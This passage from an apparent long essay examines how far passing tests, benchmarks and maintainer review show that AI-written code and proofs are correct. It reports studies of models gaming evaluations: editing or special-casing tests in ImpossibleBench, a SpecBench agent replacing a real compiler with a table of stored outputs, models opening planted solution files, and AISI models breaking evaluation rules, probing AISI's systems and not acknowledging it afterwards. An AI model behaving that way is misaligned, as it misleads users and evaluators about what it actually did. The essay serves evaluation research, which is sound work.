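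The formula's weakest assumption is that a and b are the same for every model. If they were, correcting the scores would never reorder a leaderboard, because a higher observed score would always mean a higher true rate. Under SWE-ABS's stronger tests, all 30 agents changed rank, and the top agent fell to fifth. Many of the agents had been within a point of each other, so some of the changes may be due to chance, but the agents' wrong patches probably also differ in how easily tests catch them.

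The assumption matters most when scores are close to 100%. With an a of 0.3, the formula gives a true rate of at least 99% for the 99.4% score on the repaired version of Pro. But most of a strong model's remaining mistakes may be ones the tests cannot detect. If no test checks a requirement, every patch that overlooks it can pass, so a is close to 1 for those mistakes. Dan and colleagues wrote almost no new tests and discarded 33 tasks whose tests were insufficient, whereas Yao and colleagues had found faults in 219 of the 751 passing attempts they examined on the original version. The 99.4% score is therefore much stronger evidence that the tests no longer reject good patches than that they catch bad ones.

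### What a run of passes shows about the failure rate

Under the right conditions, a run of passed tests gives a precise answer to how often a single program will fail in use.

Suppose the program fails on a share p of its inputs, and testers draw n inputs independently and at random. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so large that this chance is below 5%, a clean run would have been a surprise, and the testers can rule out that value of p with 95% confidence. The largest p that survives is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, that solution is close to:

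*p = 3/n*

Sixty passes and no failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5%. At that rate, a program handling a million requests a day would fail 50,000 times a day. Bounding the rate at one in a billion would take three billion runs without a failure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a target of one failure in 10,000 demands for the safety protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. By the same reasoning, 99% confidence in that target requires about 46,000 tests without a failure.

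The bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that testers must generate each input with the probability it has in operation, a distribution called the operational profile. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) adds that conclusions about reliability depend on that profile being accurate. Testers may not yet know the profile for new software.

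Hand-picked tests break these conditions. Developers choose the cases that come to mind, so a case they overlooked while writing the program is likely to be missing from the tests too. The tests are seldom independent, since ten tests of nearly the same input provide little more evidence than one. Programmers, and AI agents that can run the tests, also keep changing a program until it passes, and the tests are then no longer a fresh sample. A program that passes sixty hand-picked tests could therefore have a failure rate of 0.1% or 40%, and the formula can't show which.

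Hand-picked tests can find faults at least as well as randomly sampled ones. An experienced tester of a sorting function will try the empty list at once, while random sampling might produce it only rarely. But hand-picked tests are valuable because they don't follow the operational profile (how often each input occurs in actual use), so they give no estimate of how often the program will fail.

Random tests have the opposite weakness, since most of them run on common inputs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a safety monitor that can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, about one in 175 of those it receives. Sixty random tests would all miss these inputs 71% of the time. The paper's tool first uses a logic solver to prove that the program is correct on every input below 50. It then runs random tests only on the rest, where each test is about 175 times as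 informative. This still bounds the overall failure rate, but with far fewer runs.

### Measuring the tests themselves

When no operational profile is available, developers can at least measure how thorough their tests are. The simplest measure is code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Measuring it reveals code that no test runs. Tests with high coverage can still miss errors, because a test can run a line without checking what the line computed.

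Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects mistakes. A tool repeatedly plants a small fault in a working program, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and runs the tests. The suite's score is the share of planted faults that make a test fail. Yu and colleagues used a more demanding version in which a language model wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and another step then wrote tests to reject them. Their first set of extra tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of Verified's 500 tasks. Increasing code coverage with tests aimed at lines that had not been run raised this only to 198, while adding tests for the planted faults raised it to 251.

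Some planted changes are not faults. For example, insertion sort can place a new item before or after any equal items. For whole numbers the result is identical, so no test can distinguish the two versions, and a low mutation score may partly reflect such harmless changes. For people sorted by age, the same change could be a real fault, because it reverses the order of people of the same age. Yu and colleagues used a majority vote of three language models to decide whether changes were real faults. Mutation testing also starts from existing code, so it is unlikely to reveal a requirement that the code's author forgot.

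Property-based testing replaces individual examples with a general rule. For sorting, the rule might be that the output must be in order and a rearrangement of the input. A tool then generates hundreds or thousands of random lists and checks the rule on each one, so a function that only stores the answers to five known tests would fail almost immediately. When a function fails on a list, the tool usually searches for a shorter list that also makes it fail, which makes the fault easier to find.

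The rule can be too weak, as a formal specification can, and the choice of random inputs also matters. Suppose a function sorts correctly but drops repeated numbers, and the tool fills each list with twenty numbers drawn evenly from about four billion. Only about one list in 23 million will contain a repeat, so testing will almost certainly miss the fault even if the rule is perfect. Well-designed tools therefore generate small and repeated values more often than even sampling would. The 3/n bound applies to whatever distribution the tool uses, so a thousand passes mean the function probably fails on fewer than 0.3% of lists generated the same way, and users' lists may be very different.

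Fuzzing, the method that found the two bugs around lean-zip, usually checks only whether the program crashes. That makes it easy to set up, but it misses wrong answers. If a trusted program does the same job, the fuzzer can compare the two programs' outputs instead.

Comparing a program with a reference version tests it only on the inputs used. KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write code for graphics processors, compares the two on random data. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that KernelBench overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random tests were not thorough enough. They recommend varying the range of values, the types of data and the way the data are laid out in memory, and checking that the inputs can affect the output. Their example is a function common in neural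 networks, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If every random input is negative, a program that always returns zero passes every test.

Many fuzzers also track which parts of a program each input reaches, and build new inputs from those that reached something new. This helps them find rare crashes that random inputs would miss. But it also makes their inputs unrepresentative of ordinary use, so the 105 million clean runs on lean-zip's verified code do not imply a failure rate of three in 105 million for ordinary files.

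## Whether the pass was earned

A patch that passes thorough tests is evidence of a model's skill only if the model worked out the fix itself. It might instead have reproduced the published fix from its training data, found it on the computer it was using, or written code that handles little beyond the tests it could see. A copied fix can still be good, but code fitted to the visible tests may fail on anything those tests leave out.

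### Remembered solutions

SWE-bench's tasks come from public fixes, so a model trained on open-source code has probably seen some of those fixes. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data includes a benchmark's problems or solutions. OpenAI noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had judged almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the issue did not specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django.

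To assess the extent of the problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's description, reference patch and tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

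Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced the issue's text and the whole patch, including the new pattern for valid usernames. GPT-5.2-Chat was given part of a sentence about avoiding a database query when the username is missing. It named the right file and method and wrote the fix, including a check for a missing password that was not in the hint.

The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker than OpenAI suggests. The model named the right file and method, and it quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. But the repair deleted those lines, so they belong to the old code, which every model receives with the task. The question also revealed what the repair was meant to stop.

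OpenAI published examples of contaminated tasks but no count, so nobody can use the examples to correct a score. A model that can recall a fix when questioned may not use it while working, although OpenAI did find evidence that models succeed more often on problems they have seen. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete patch.

Whether a remembered fix counts as earned depends on what the score is for. Knowing a popular project's history helps anyone who works on it. But if a company wants to know how well a model will repair its private code, a score that partly reflects remembered public fixes will be too high.

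### Answers found in the environment

A model working as an agent can search the computer it runs on, and sometimes the internet. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine coding models 20 hard repair tasks with every copy of the answers removed. Nearly all the models still looked for an answer on some tasks, mostly the harder ones, though Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did. Because none of the searches could succeed, the experiment shows that models tend to look for answers but doesn't estimate how many passes on other benchmarks are unearned.

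The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw similar behaviour in its hacking evaluations, where a model has to break into a simulated system within stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to break the rules in some runs, with no clear trend as models became more capable. In one evaluation that a set-up mistake had made impossible to solve, the model tried so persistently to reach AISI's own systems that it set off a security alert. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI calls the behaviour cheating without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.

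The result can depend on how evaluators count runs in which the model cheated. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours if runs with detected cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the runs as failures may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly.

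It is hard to tell from a finished patch where the answer came from, so some researchers now plant the answers. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, gave each of 89 programming tasks a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, and recorded whether the model opened those files. They ran five models with no warning and with four increasingly specific warnings. The table gives the share of tasks on which each model opened the files.

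| Model | No warning | Avoid any loophole | Avoid a possible leak of information | Do not open solutions or tests | Do not read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 16% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 17% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 12% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 25% | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 60% | 52% | 7% | 16% |

The first column is poor evidence of misconduct. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the note only explains what the files are for. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. A pass obtained by reading the tests is still unearned, so the column matters to anyone who runs a benchmark and might leak an answer by accident.

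The general warning in the second column is the most realistic, because benchmark designers can ask models not to cheat but cannot list loopholes they don't know about. It roughly halved the rate at which four of the models opened the files. Gemini's rate rose from 48% to 60%, which could be due to chance with fewer than 90 runs in each column, but there is no sign that the warning helped. Under this warning, models opened the files more often on harder tasks, where a benchmark is supposed to be most informative. The rates are lower bounds on cheating, since the monitoring detects only the planted loophole. They also count file openings, and some of the models that opened the files might have solved the task anyway.

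### Programs fitted to the visible tests

Even when it has no answer to copy, a model can tailor a program to the tests it has been given. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a verifier's approval without doing the intended task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure reward hacking with held-out tests, which the model never sees.

SpecBench has 30 tasks, each of which asks for a complete program built from a written specification. The smallest is a parser for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines in the reference version, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests, 59 per task on average, each exercise one feature. The held-out tests, 93 on average, combine those features. For a database, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while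 a held-out test may require all three in one query. The specification demands that such combinations work, and the reference program passes both sets. The measure is:

*gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed*

Strong and weak models both passed nearly all the visible tests, so only the held-out tests separated them. The gap between visible and held-out pass rates also grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, or about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. These figures describe the worst runs, and size is only a rough predictor of the gap (R² = 0.21, or about a fifth of the variation). Some small programs have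 features that interact in difficult ways, and some large ones divide easily into separate parts.

In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. It first wrote a real one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a table, and wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up each program and returned the stored output. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The run's search procedure selected it over the real compiler because it had the higher visible score.

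A positive gap does not always reflect gaming, although Zhao and colleagues argue that it does because the held-out tests add no new requirements. An honest programmer of limited skill would have a gap too. Suppose each feature of a program works in 90% of situations, independently of the others. A test of one feature then passes 90% of the time, but a test that needs three features passes only 73% of the time (0.9³), a gap of 17 points with no gaming. If the programmer then fixes every failure in the visible tests, the 90% rises towards 100%, while the 73% may hardly change.

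Much of the evidence from SpecBench fits this innocent explanation. Weaker models had larger gaps, and deliberate exploits like the table of answers were rare. More often, agents built each feature separately, and the features did not work together. One database with this problem passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, and Zhao and colleagues say it was not deliberate reward hacking.

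They also gave the agents visible tests that combine features. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could apparently make the features work together but had lacked the feedback. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely changed, as one would expect if the combinations were too hard for the agents.

The gap therefore measures how far the visible tests overestimate a program, not whether the agent intended to cheat. Someone deciding whether to use the program needs to know the overestimate whatever its cause. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because better visible tests can help an honest agent that lacks feedback, but give an agent that games tests more answers to store.

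### Tests that no honest program should pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (*ImpossibleBench*, 2025) distinguished gaming the tests from lack of ability by trying to make honest success impossible. They used a model to alter the tests in two existing benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the written task. One version changes a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. The other keeps the original test and adds a contradictory one, so that a function has to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. In the main experiments, they told models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was faulty. An honest model should score zero on these tasks, whatever its ability.

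GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short programming problems with one changed answer, it passed only 2.9%. Models sometimes edited the tests despite being told not to, and sometimes wrote code that detected a test and returned the expected output.

Models may have earned some of the SWE-bench passes honestly. Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the developer's original repair failed the altered tests, but such repairs often include details that the issue never mentions. A model that follows an altered test on one of those details has not disobeyed any instruction. Even one of the paper's two printed examples looks possible to pass. Its tests require an error message that matches "random_attr" and one that matches "prop", and a single message containing both would satisfy them.

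Short problems with contradictory tests don't have this weakness, since a function can't return two different numbers for one input without cheating. On these problems, the cheating rate depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. When the instructions asked only for a function that followed the specification and passed all the tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time. When they also told it to stop if a test was flawed, the rate fell to 1%. With the same change, the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from above 85% to 33%.

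Such large changes suggest that models often take the tests to be the real instruction. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study by Thaman that supports this reading. The model wrote out a rationale in 72% of the study's reward-hacking episodes, and Thaman suggests that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A pass on an impossible task is good evidence that the model broke the specification, but weaker evidence that it meant to deceive anyone.

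Two changes to the set-up also reduced cheating. Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate on the altered SWE-bench tasks close to zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Letting the model end its run by asking for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

More recent models still behave this way. Roth and colleagues ran the four non-Gemini models in their table on ImpossibleBench, and each passed between 78% and 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another benchmark for reward hacking, the same four cheated at most 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often of the four but had the lowest pass rate on ImpossibleBench. These benchmarks evidently measure different behaviors, so a low rate on one is weak evidence of a low rate on the others.

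### Many attempts at one problem

A wrong answer can also pass by luck if the model has enough attempts. Suppose that a checker accepts 2% of wrong answers, and that a model makes 100 independent attempts at a problem it cannot solve. The probability that the checker accepts at least one of them is:

*1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87*

Someone who sees only the accepted answer will probably take it for a success.

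If the model is sometimes right, the earlier formula for an accepted proof applies, with p as the share of attempts that are right. That formula does not include the number of attempts, so making more attempts cannot raise the chance that an accepted answer is right. The table shows results for a hypothetical checker that accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, and a user who takes the first answer it accepts.

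| Share of attempts that are right | Chance that the checker accepts something in 100 attempts | Chance that the accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | 98% |
| 10% | almost 100% | 85% |
| 1% | 95% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 88% | 5% |
| 0% | 87% | 0% |

The middle column hardly changes, so a team that records only whether something passed could barely tell a model that is right half the time from one that is never right.

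This matters because repeated sampling is a common way to improve a model's results. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) showed that the share of problems with at least one correct answer keeps growing as a model makes more attempts, and that many attempts by a weak model can outperform one by a stronger model. It also warned that the rare correct answers are useful only if a verifier can pick them out.

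Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed how much an imperfect verifier limits resampling. They accepted programs that passed the original HumanEval and MBPP tests, then used much larger sets of tests to check which of those were correct. The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For some models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's first-try accuracy, so no number of attempts could let them catch up.

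More attempts can even do harm. A model usually solves the easy problems within a few tries, so later attempts go to problems it can rarely solve, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that human readers rejected some of the answers an automatic check had accepted, however many answers the model generated, and that these false positives were more common on harder problems.

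Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an example of how much problems can vary in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right on 27% of its attempts at 128 mathematics problems. If the problems had all been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them within ten attempts. It solved 61%, because there were 44 that it almost never got right.

Iyengar also found that HumanEval's tests accept 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. This is consistent with the finding that weaker models' accepted programs are more often wrong, because weaker models write more wrong programs to begin with. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the checker accepted every correct program, then at those two acceptance rates about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong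 model's. Because a strong model's mistakes are harder for tests to catch, a false-accept rate measured on last year's model may be too low for this year's.

Researchers disagree about how well a small trial can predict the results of many attempts. Dorner et al. (2026), in *ROC-N-Reroll*, proved that it generally can't, because accuracy depends on the whole curve relating the right answers a verifier accepts to the wrong ones it accepts. Iyengar forecasts the results by assuming a particular form for the variation between problems and for the verifier's errors. With 32 trial attempts per problem and a simulated verifier, these forecasts were off by an average of 1.9 points over runs of up to 8,192 attempts, compared with 7.6 for extending the trend. With real tests, the advantage over extending the trend was only 0.6 points. The two findings are compatible, since a forecast can work when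 its assumptions hold, but they make a small trial a risky basis for trusting a very long search.

Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as the exception, because a checker that accepts no wrong proofs imposes no such limit. That is nearly true for honest attempts to prove a statement that matches what people intended. But if the statement is easier than intended, more attempts make the model more likely to find a proof of the easier claim.

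Selection can favour deliberate exploits as well as lucky guesses. SpecBench's search procedure replaced a real compiler with a table of answers because it ranked programs by the tests the agent could see. Longer searches did not remove the gap, and the worst gaps grew in several settings.

A better procedure is to choose an answer with one set of tests and then run a second set on that answer alone. In the example of the unsolvable problem, if the second set also accepts 2% of wrong answers, independently of the first, the chance of accepting a wrong answer falls from 87% to about 1.7%. If the team instead runs both sets on new attempts until an answer passes both, the chance is about 4% over 100 attempts and rises with each further attempt. Both figures are too low if the two sets leave the same requirement untested.

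## What reviewers reject in work that passes

A second set of tests cannot catch a patch that breaks a requirement nobody wrote down, and open-source projects have many such requirements. A patch enters a project only if a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, agrees to merge it. Maintainers want a patch to fix the reported fault, follow the project's conventions, reuse its existing functions and leave unrelated code alone. Issues rarely mention the last three, and SWE-bench's tests barely check for them.

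### METR's two studies of mergeable code

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports a small first comparison of test results with human review. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge. Of the four that had passed the tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated very roughly that a person would need another 26 minutes to make a passing patch mergeable.

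One task asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text and treats each emoji as a single character. The agent's code returns early if the character count is zero, but it calculates that count as the length of a list plus one, so the count is never zero and the check does nothing. No test of the function's output could detect this, but everyone who later reads the code has to work out why the check is there.

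In March 2026 METR published a larger study, in which four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR included the other 31 as a secondary check for patches the tests had failed unfairly. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch, and asked them to overlook missing tests because it had not asked the models to write any.

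The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% would become 50%. On average, the models' merge rates were 35 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. These gaps imply an average SWE-bench score of about 58% and an average merge rate of about 23%, or 34% after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the passing patches even after the adjustment.

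METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline, which rests on only 47 human patches. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points, still a substantial difference. The baseline may also be too demanding, because the human patches had already been through review and a maintainer might have recognised some of them.

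The maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each patch. Some patches did not fix the reported fault and some broke other code, which better tests could have revealed. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Maintainers merged hardly more of Claude 4 Opus's patches than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of Opus's failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

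METR also found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than SWE-bench scores (standard error 5.5). For only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn the trend went the other way. The study therefore does not establish whether the gap is growing.

METR does not claim that the models could not write mergeable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks that better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. A rejected first draft is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot write mergeable code, but better evidence of what a user will get from a single unsupervised attempt.

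### Newer models

The evidence on 2026 models comes from studies with other designs. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) presents a 150-task benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote the grading criteria and spent more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are "blockers", and the maintainers would refuse outright any patch that failed one. Such a patch scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted share of the remaining points.

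One task was to send every warning in a program through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output is identical today, but if the maintainers later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainers considered this serious enough to block Claude's code.

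The best model in June scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version released in October, Claude Opus 5.5 has the top score, 45.5%. The best system solves 99.4% of the tasks in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, but the scores are not directly comparable, because FrontierCode's tasks are different and many of its criteria concern plain correctness. Some of those correctness criteria are also unwritten. For example, if an issue reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, Cognition expects the model to fix both.

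Other results are more favourable to the models. The task in Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) is to rewrite the live collaboration system of a program called Proof, which kept crashing. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, and two senior human engineers scored 89 and 96. Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 33.5. The comparison covers one task and two people, but it suggests that models can improve quickly at design as well as at passing tests. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a terminal emulator, estimates that 80% of the patches he receives involve AI. He writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that over the past year AI fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right.

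In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

### Whether maintainers' judgement is a sound standard

The maintainers rejected a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, which may make them seem too inconsistent to serve as a standard. Many of those rejections were probably over details, since the maintainers rated the human patches, on average, as 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR therefore tried a more lenient measure, which counted a patch as a success if it was more than 80% of the way there. The gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgments stayed about the same, so minor objections do not explain it.

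Prejudice against AI might explain some of the rejections. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers on how willing they would be to accept changes that had passed a project's automatic checks. For refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the change if AI had made it, and 21 were more willing. The patches that METR's maintainers reviewed were not labelled as AI-made, but METR concedes that the maintainers could have guessed from the style. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers who dismissed patches as low-quality AI work mostly gave no reason. The reasons they did give ranged from "looks AI to me" to build failures.

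Maintainers also accept patches that do not work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged AI patches meant to make programs faster. Nine produced no significant gain or made the program slower. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged patches by AI agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' patches. Maintainers do not always enforce good style either. According to *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), many merged AI patches introduced new warnings from Pylint, which checks Python code for errors and poor style.

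A maintainer's decision is therefore good evidence of what the maintainer wants but much weaker evidence of whether the code works. Maintainers' preferences still matter, because they have to maintain the code and what they want is part of the intent. But two maintainers of the same project may want different things. METR randomly divided scikit-learn's patches between the project's two maintainers, so the study doesn't measure how often they would agree.

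Those preferences may also change. MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that some projects now refuse all outside patches and have their own AI agents write the changes. If agents also read most of the code, conventions meant for human readers could matter less. METR considered this possibility in 2025 but thought it somewhat unlikely, since documentation and clean code seem useful in any large project.

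### What a checked proof can lack

Mathematicians also want more from a proof than a guarantee that the theorem is true. Henry Yuen presumed that Astra's proof about quantum games was correct before he understood it. Alpöge's 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis came without a paper.

In June 2026 a working group of sixteen published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. The group holds that a proof should make clear why its conclusion is true, that named authors should take credit and responsibility for it, and that mathematicians should judge its depth, difficulty and significance. It warns that models often fail to cite the human work they draw on, and that companies announce results in press releases before other mathematicians can evaluate them. It also fears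 that researchers will choose problems because they suit automated methods. Its remedies include human descriptions of the central arguments, disclosure of the tools used, and formal verification where appropriate.

A proof checker helps with only part of attribution. A program can list every library theorem that a Lean proof uses, but the list does not record where the main idea came from. If a model took the idea from a paper in its training data and proved each step afresh, the paper's author would not appear in the list.

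Some AI results do meet mathematicians' standard of interest. In May OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers said he would without hesitation recommend the proof to *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal. Lean could not have made that judgement, because it checks whether a theorem's proof is valid, not whether the theorem is important.

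Someone can also add a missing explanation later. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann hypothesis proof is an attempt at this, and people who write such guides at least know that the theorem is true. The declaration's complaint is strongest when nobody explains the proof, since mathematicians use the ideas in one proof to find others.

### Asking authors to explain their work

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, now requires authors to understand the work they submit. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI tools let people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The committee worried that such authors couldn't answer basic questions about their talks. It also feared a surge in submissions, and STOC has since received 1,665 for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the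 two previous years.

Authors may submit at most five papers, under their own names, and the submissions are public. Authors and reviewers may use AI. The main test of understanding is a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the problem, the ideas behind the proof and the main difficulties. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers do not have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits. STOC's committee may also reject a paper without a full review if its writing is too opaque.

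These rules test the authors, so a rejection may reveal little about the proof or the model that found it. A correct and important result could be rejected because its author explains it badly, which is reasonable for a conference meant partly to bring researchers together to learn from each other. A more serious weakness is that the talks are recorded, so reviewers cannot ask questions. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, and someone who has rehearsed a good script can sound better informed than they are. A short live interview would test understanding better, but with 1,665 papers it would take far more of the reviewers' time. The committee describes all the rules as experiments.

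### Which of these wants could become checks

Programs can already check some of what maintainers want. Lu and colleagues run each project's build and style checks, and limit which files a patch may change and by how much. They also run the model's new tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes before the repair is no evidence that the repair worked. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the tests that came with 17 of 28 merged speed fixes passed without the fix.

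| What reviewers want | What a program can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent style | Whether the code follows the project's written rules | Which rules are worth having |
| A focused patch | How many files and lines it changes | Whether a larger change was necessary |
| Useful new tests | Whether they fail on the old code | Whether they test the right behaviour |
| Good design | Known faults, such as duplicated code | Whether future changes will be easy |
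| Credit to earlier work | Whether the cited works exist, and which library theorems a proof uses | Where the ideas came from |
| Explanation | Whether the paper includes one | Whether readers understand it |
| Interest | Very little | Whether the result matters |

Many unwritten expectations can become checks once someone notices them. After seeing the warning function misused, a maintainer could write a rule against it in a few minutes. But few people would have thought of the rule beforehand, and the next patch may go wrong in some other way. Each new check can also be gamed or too strict. For example, a limit on patch size might lead a model to leave out a necessary change. To find such problems, Lu and colleagues have each task's author try to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then write a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether it fails. They leave readability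 and design to an AI judge, whose verdicts may be useful but are still subjective.

Explanation and interest are harder to check because they depend on readers. A program could quiz people who have read a proof, but someone would have to write good questions and find the readers. Interest depends on what other researchers already know and what they want to do next, so a fixed procedure would soon be out of date. This also makes it harder to train models to produce interesting work, since reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt. In November, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

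## Why passing tests says little about security and robustness

Users expect a program to withstand attack and to keep working when conditions change, but they seldom write these requirements down. A program is secure if no input an adversary might choose makes it do harm. It is robust if it still works on inputs and in conditions unlike those in its tests. A high pass rate on typical inputs doesn't guarantee security or robustness.

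Suppose a bank's program checks whether an account holds enough money for a payment. It works correctly for all but one of the billion amounts a customer can enter, and it approves that one whatever the balance. A million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing the fault, and honest customers will rarely trigger it. But a thief who knows the amount can enter it every time and get every payment approved.

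Whether the fault also makes the program fragile depends on how its inputs change. If the program fails on a share p of the inputs it was tested for, and no input becomes more than k times as common in the new conditions, then:

*new failure rate ≤ k × p*

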